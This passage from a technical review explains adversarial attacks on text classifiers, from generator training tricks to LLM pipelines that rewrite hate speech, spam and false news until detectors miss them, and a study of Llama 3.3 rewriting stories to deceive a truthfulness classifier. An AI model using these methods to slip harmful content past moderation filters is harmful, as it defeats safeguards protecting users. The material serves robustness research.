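The first version attacked in only one direction. The classifier still labelled 99.8% of the rewritten positive reviews correctly, but only 28.4% of the negative ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that putting words of one sentiment into every review was easier than attacking in both directions. They then changed the loss so that only the class with the higher attack loss counted in each batch, which forced the generator to attack both classes.

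Three more changes were meant to preserve the original label. Two annotators judged a small sample of rewrites from the class-balanced version and from each later version.

| Version | Original sentiment | Unclear sentiment | Opposite sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced base | 12% | 80% | 8% |
| Label smoothing | 46% | 44% | 10% |
| Label smoothing and antonym-separating word vectors | 64% | 28% | 8% |
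| The same, with copying | 68% | 30% | 2% |

Label smoothing changes the attack's goal. Instead of a 100% probability for the wrong class, the generator aims for something like 60%. If the loss is the cross-entropy to that target, and p is the classifier's probability of the wrong class, the loss is

−0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p).

This is lowest at p = 0.6 and rises on both sides. The next table applies it to the four-text example, where the wrong class is "negative".

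| Text | Probability of "negative" | Ordinary attack loss | Smoothed attack loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| a warm, funny film | 2% | 3.91 | 2.36 |
| a quietly devastating film | 40% | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| not a dull minute in it | 70% | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| a bad, bad film | 99% | 0.01 | 1.85 |

The ordinary loss is lowest for the insult, but the smoothed loss is lowest for "not a dull minute in it", the only valid attack, even without a discriminator. One or two negative words may be enough to reach 60%, and more would raise the loss, so training doesn't push the generator to fill a review with them.

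The smoothed loss still has no term for the human label. A mildly critical review that the classifier labels negative with 60% confidence gets the best possible score, while a valid attack that fools the classifier with 99% confidence gets a poor one. Xu and colleagues also left out the class-balancing rule when they added smoothing, so the rise from 12% to 46% may not be due to smoothing alone.

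The next change was to use counter-fitted word vectors. Programs usually learn word vectors from the contexts in which words occur, so opposites such as "cheap" and "pricey" end up close together, and the similarity term changes very little when the generator swaps one for the other. Counter-fitting uses dictionaries of synonyms and antonyms to move words with the same meaning together and opposites apart. Replacing "great" with "awful" is then penalized more than replacing it with "superb".

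Copying lets the generator rewrite only a few positions and keeps every other word of the original. A classifier's attention layer gives these positions the most weight, and they often hold sentiment words such as "awesome" and "bad". The generator can therefore still replace the words that carry the opinion, but it can't add new opinions elsewhere, and the rest of the review still supports the original sentiment. The clearest gain was in closeness to the original, with a standard measure of word overlap rising from 79.9 to 85.7.

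All the annotators' percentages are even numbers, which would fit 50 judgements per version. If so, copying preserved the sentiment of only two more texts, which could easily be chance, but the difference between 12% and 46% is too large for that.

The 12% is close to what Ren and colleagues measured without discriminators (15% and 12%), but Xu and colleagues' annotators could also mark the sentiment as unclear. They did so for most of the failures, and only 8% of the texts expressed the opposite sentiment. In this system at least, the attack loss damaged reviews far more often than it reversed their sentiment. Something similar may have happened to Ren and colleagues' reviews, since their very high perplexity without discriminators suggests widespread damage.

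The final 68% is not far below the roughly 75% that Ren and colleagues reached with discriminators. But Xu and colleagues kept their attack weak to compare quality, and fewer than a quarter of the rewrites in this version fooled the classifier. Ren and colleagues' success rate was above 90%, although against a much weaker classifier.

Crowd workers then judged 50 successful rewrites from each of three attacks, at each of two attack strengths. They found TextFooler's texts the most natural and the closest to the originals, but the autoencoder's texts kept the original sentiment most often. In one negative review, TextFooler changed "hard to deal with" to "tough to deal with", while the autoencoder changed "avoid" to "canceling", which is clumsy but leaves the review plainly negative.

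### Retraining on low-quality texts

Xu and colleagues also trained a second copy of the classifier in alternation with the generator, giving each rewrite the label of its original text. For this experiment they used an autoencoder without copying, because the defence worked better that way. They compared the resulting classifier with ones retrained on texts from TextFooler and from HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to choose replacement words. HotFlip often picks unrelated words, such as "ginko" for "hard" in the complaint above. The table shows each classifier's accuracy under three attacks.

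| Classifier | No attack | Under HotFlip | Under TextFooler | Under the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.8% | 75.3% | 73.6% | 74.0% |
| Retrained on HotFlip texts | 96.6% | 61.2% | 66.4% | 83.2% |
| Retrained on TextFooler texts | 96.9% | 80.1% | 74.5% | 86.3% |
| Trained alongside the autoencoder | 97.2% | 97.1% | 76.5% | 90.0% |

Training on HotFlip's texts lowered the classifier's accuracy against HotFlip from 75.3% to 61.2%, the clearest case so far of adversarial training backfiring. Accuracy on ordinary reviews hardly changed, so a standard test would not have shown the drop. Xu and colleagues suspect that the low-quality texts added noise to the training data. But they didn't count how many of the texts had the wrong label, and noise can't be the whole explanation, because the same classifier became more accurate against the autoencoder.

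The classifier trained alongside the autoencoder did best in every column. It beat the original by 21.8 points against HotFlip but only 2.9 against TextFooler.

### Language-model penalties

Many of the autoencoder's failures were unreadable, and a language model can penalise unreadable text directly. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, did this in an attack that rewrites one text at a time. For each position in the text, the attack keeps a score for every word in the vocabulary, and the Gumbel-softmax turns these scores into a blend of words. The attack then adjusts the scores to lower

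attack loss + λ₁·NLL + λ₂·(1 − BERTScore).

NLL is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model assigns to the whole text. BERTScore measures how close the new text is to the original, which Atanasova and colleagues measured with a similarity model in their trigger search. It uses vectors that depend on context to find the best match in the new text for each word of the original, then averages the match scores, giving rare words more weight.

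The attack loss falls to zero once the wrong class leads by a set margin, so, like label smoothing, it eventually stops rewarding more extreme text. However, it stops late, because with two classes even the smallest margin that Guo and colleagues tried corresponds to 95% confidence in the wrong class.

The language-model penalty doesn't preserve a text's class unless the model was trained on that class alone. In the four-text example, suppose again that "a bad, bad film" makes up a tenth of negative reviews. A language model trained on equal numbers of positive and negative reviews would give both this phrase and "not a dull minute in it" a probability of about 5%, and so a penalty of 3.0. A model trained only on positive reviews would give the negative phrase a penalty of 6.9 and the positive one 2.3. Guo and colleagues used general models, including GPT-2 and one trained on Wikipedia articles.

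The attack cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 93.0% to 1.8% on IMDB reviews and from 95.1% to 3.5% on news stories. In Guo and colleagues' automatic and human evaluations, its changes were about as hard to notice as those of earlier attacks.

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* gives examples of attacks with and without the fluency term. In one example, a classifier had labelled a news story about Turkey's talks on joining the European Union as "World". Without the fluency term, the attack produced non-words such as "Thecom" and "accessrage", and the classifier changed its label to "Business" with 77% confidence. With the term, the attack used real words, turning "European Commission" into "eurozone Union", and the classifier chose "Business" with 100% confidence.

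"Eurozone" is a word from economic news. In another story, about sales of personal computers, the attack replaced "PC Market" with "PC Index" and "computers" with "consumers", and the label changed from "Science" to "Business". The penalty removed the gibberish but still allowed these small keyword flips. The stories still aren't really about business, or not much more than before, but the new words make them seem more like business stories to a human reader too.

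The similarity term can also miss a reversal of meaning. Guo and colleagues point out that a single edit, inserting "not", can negate a whole sentence. In one of their natural language inference examples, the original hypothesis was that the maximum concentration of pesticide in water had "no assigned value". The attack replaced "no" with "varying", and the classifier's label changed from contradiction to entailment. The new hypothesis is that such values exist, so the new label may be correct. BERTScore gives "no" little weight because the word is so common.

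### Several frozen judges at once

A model that recognises contradictions might catch a reversal of meaning that a similarity score misses. *XVD* (Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues, 2024) trains a paraphrasing model against the target classifier and two frozen models that score its rewrites. One compares the sentence vectors of the original and the rewrite. The other, a natural language inference model, estimates the probability that the original implies the rewrite. A KL penalty keeps the paraphrasing model close to its initial version, and another term penalises similar outputs for different inputs.

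The rewards from the classifier and the two judges stop increasing once they reach a threshold, so the generator gains nothing by fooling the classifier beyond that point. Label smoothing has a similar effect.

Pretrained models can be hard to combine because they split words into different pieces. The generator outputs weights for 32,100 pieces, while the classifiers and judges use a different list of 30,522. Roth and colleagues built a table that converts the generator's weights into weights for the other list. About 11,000 pieces have an exact counterpart. Most of the rest correspond to several smaller pieces, which share the weight equally. The table lets gradients pass from any of the judges to the generator. Earlier attacks needed models with the same vocabulary or could use only the pieces that all the models shared.

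The inference model comes closest to checking the class, but it tests only whether the original implies the rewrite. "A moving film with superb acting" implies "It is a film with acting", which expresses no opinion. The check can therefore catch a reversed review but may miss one that has become neutral.

Roth and colleagues report a "validated success rate", the share of texts that fool the classifier and also meet minimum scores for similarity, fluency and entailment. On Rotten Tomatoes, their generator fooled two classifiers 81% and 89% of the time, but its validated success rates were 30% and 28%. BERT-Attack, which replaces single words, reached 47% and 46%. On a collection of short texts about emotions, Roth and colleagues' generator reached 87% against one classifier. The results varied considerably between training runs.

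One successful rewrite is of a review that begins "suffers from unlikable characters". The generator replaced this with "it is characterized by characters who are unlikable", and the classifier's label changed to positive. The rewrite drops the strong word "suffers" but adds no praise. A reader would still call it criticism, so the attack is valid.

No people rated the texts, and the scores that define a validated success are closely related to the scores that the generator was trained to satisfy. A text that exploits a weakness in the inference model during training may well pass the entailment check afterwards. Roth and colleagues also had to stop training early because the text got worse if training went on too long, a common problem when the models that score the text are frozen.

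Their comparison included one GAN, the attack by Zhao, Dua and Singh that searches for nearby codes. It had a validated success rate of zero in all 12 tests, although it fooled the classifiers between 35% and 84% of the time. This is weak evidence about class-specific discriminators, because that GAN learned from unlabelled text. The test also requires the text to be close to an original, which a discriminator isn't trained to enforce.

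### Large language models that rewrite and check

A large language model can replace both the trained generator and the judges. *From Insight to Exploit* uses one model for several jobs by changing its instructions. The model first explains why the target classifier, itself a language model, labelled a text as spam or hate speech. It then turns the explanation into instructions for a rewrite, writes the new text, and scores its similarity to the original from 1 to 10. If the target still classifies the text correctly or the similarity score is too low, the pipeline repeats the process, for up to eight rounds. The minimum score was 7 with GPT-4o as the checker and 6 with Llama 3.

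With GPT-4o as both attacker and target, the attack worked on 97% of hateful or offensive tweets, 75% of toxic comments, 65% of false political statements and 52% of spam text messages. The writing was natural enough that a perplexity filter, set to reject 1% of ordinary texts, missed at least 91% of the attacks in every test.

The only human check on meaning was the researchers' own inspection of the texts, which revealed problems with the automatic score. In a simpler version of the pipeline, many rewrites of spam contained only fragments of the original, yet Llama 3 rated them as highly similar. In some false news stories, the attacking model invented scenarios and still received high scores.

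Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, used a stricter check on question answering. They reworded questions to make a language model misuse the passage it had to answer from. Another language model decided whether the old and new questions each implied the other. Requiring implication in both directions closes the gap in Roth and colleagues' check, because a question that has lost part of its content no longer implies the original.

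One of their tests shows how often a similarity score accepts changes that a stricter check rejects. The attack replaced single words in a question and had to keep the cosine similarity between the original and altered questions' sentence vectors above a threshold, which ranged from 0.75 to 0.99. It appeared to succeed 80% to 100% of the time before the stricter check, but only 0% to 20% afterwards. At every threshold, the check rejected at least three quarters of the apparent successes. The rates appear to come from only 12 to 15 questions, so they are rough, but the pattern was the same for both models tested.

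Two people applied the same rules as the language-model checker to 150 examples. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement with them was 0.68 and 0.64, and their agreement with each other was 0.63. The model was therefore about as reliable as a second person, though people often disagree on this question.

One published attack changed "Who are the competitors of Hercules Capital?" to "Which companies compete with Hercules Capital and belong to the same industry?" The model answered the first question with a list that included banks and finance companies, but replied that it couldn't answer the second. The new question adds a condition, so the refusal is at least partly defensible.

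Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, used human readers instead. They asked people and Llama 3.3 to rewrite personal stories so that a classifier would mistake true ones for invented ones, or the reverse. Each attacker had up to ten attempts per story and saw the classifier's confidence after each. A separate group of 349 people then rated how realistically a story followed from a three-sentence summary of the original, on a scale from 1 to 5.

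Unaltered stories scored 3.56 on average, human rewrites 3.15 and model rewrites 3.66. The difference between the model's rewrites and the originals could be due to chance, but the human rewrites were clearly worse. Pfründer and colleagues removed the 70 lowest-rated human rewrites and none of the model's. They describe an earlier comparison in which human word substitutions stayed valid more often than automatic ones. By this measure, a language model that rewrites whole texts now keeps to the original better than people do.

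The measure is loose, because a three-sentence summary leaves out most of a story, and a rewrite could change many details and still follow from the summary. It also doesn't test the class, which no reader could do in this task. A story is true if the events happened, whatever words describe them, so a rewrite that keeps the facts keeps its label, and the keyword flip has no exact counterpart. This makes the task easier than sentiment, where the wording determines the class.

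### Is the keyword flip gone, or only fluent?

A general language-model penalty only makes adversarial text fluent, as the "eurozone" and "irredeemably disgusting garbage" examples show. A large language model that compares whole texts can also catch changes in meaning. *From Insight to Exploit* gives the example of two sentences that call the same project "a complete success" and "a complete failure". Their BERTScore similarity was 0.96 out of 1, and the cosine similarity of their sentence vectors was 0.82. GPT-4o rated their similarity 1 out of 10, so its check would have rejected a rewrite that crudely reversed the original's meaning.

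In an opposite example from the same study, the pipeline turned a spam message into a polite notice about changes to a monthly bill, with the same phone number. The cosine similarity was only 0.29, but the new message still served the spammer's purpose, so it was probably a valid attack.

Many of the texts that got past the checker no longer belonged to their original class but didn't belong to the opposite one either. The researchers noticed that rewritten hate speech and toxic comments were often less aggressive than the originals. One tweet rated a person from 1 to 10 and used an insult. The rewrite instructions called for the same meaning without "any hateful or offensive language", and the new tweet replaced the insult with "this person". If the task is to detect offensive language, following those instructions means changing the class. The pipeline did this by removing the word that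 made the tweet offensive, much as Ren and colleagues' generator changed a review's class by adding the word that made it negative.

The checker accepted such texts because it scored similarity of meaning, and most of the tweet's meaning survived. A more capable model given the same instructions might not help. A checker would do better if it labelled the rewrite without seeing the original and then compared that label with the original's, although it might share the target's mistakes, especially if the target is the same model.

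Not every success depends on removing the words that define a class. The classifiers seem too sensitive to slang. *From Insight to Exploit* reports that a toxicity detector scored a sentence telling people not to use a particular insult at 0.97. A comment that stays hostile without swearing can therefore be a valid attack. Nobody has asked independent readers whether the rewritten tweets and comments were still hateful, so the share of valid attacks among that 97% is unknown.

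Pfründer and colleagues' experiment suggests that a language model can also mislead a classifier without looking for keywords. When they asked Llama 3.3 to paraphrase invented stories, without mentioning a classifier or deception, the classifier labelled 35% of the results true. When they told it the goal, 54% passed on the first attempt and 91% within ten. But even with ten attempts and the classifier's feedback, it made only 4% of true stories look invented, while people managed 52%. Llama 3.3 kept writing faithful paraphrases that the classifier still labelled correctly, whereas an attack loss would have kept pushing a trained generator towards any words that lowered the classifier's confidence, even if they changed the story.
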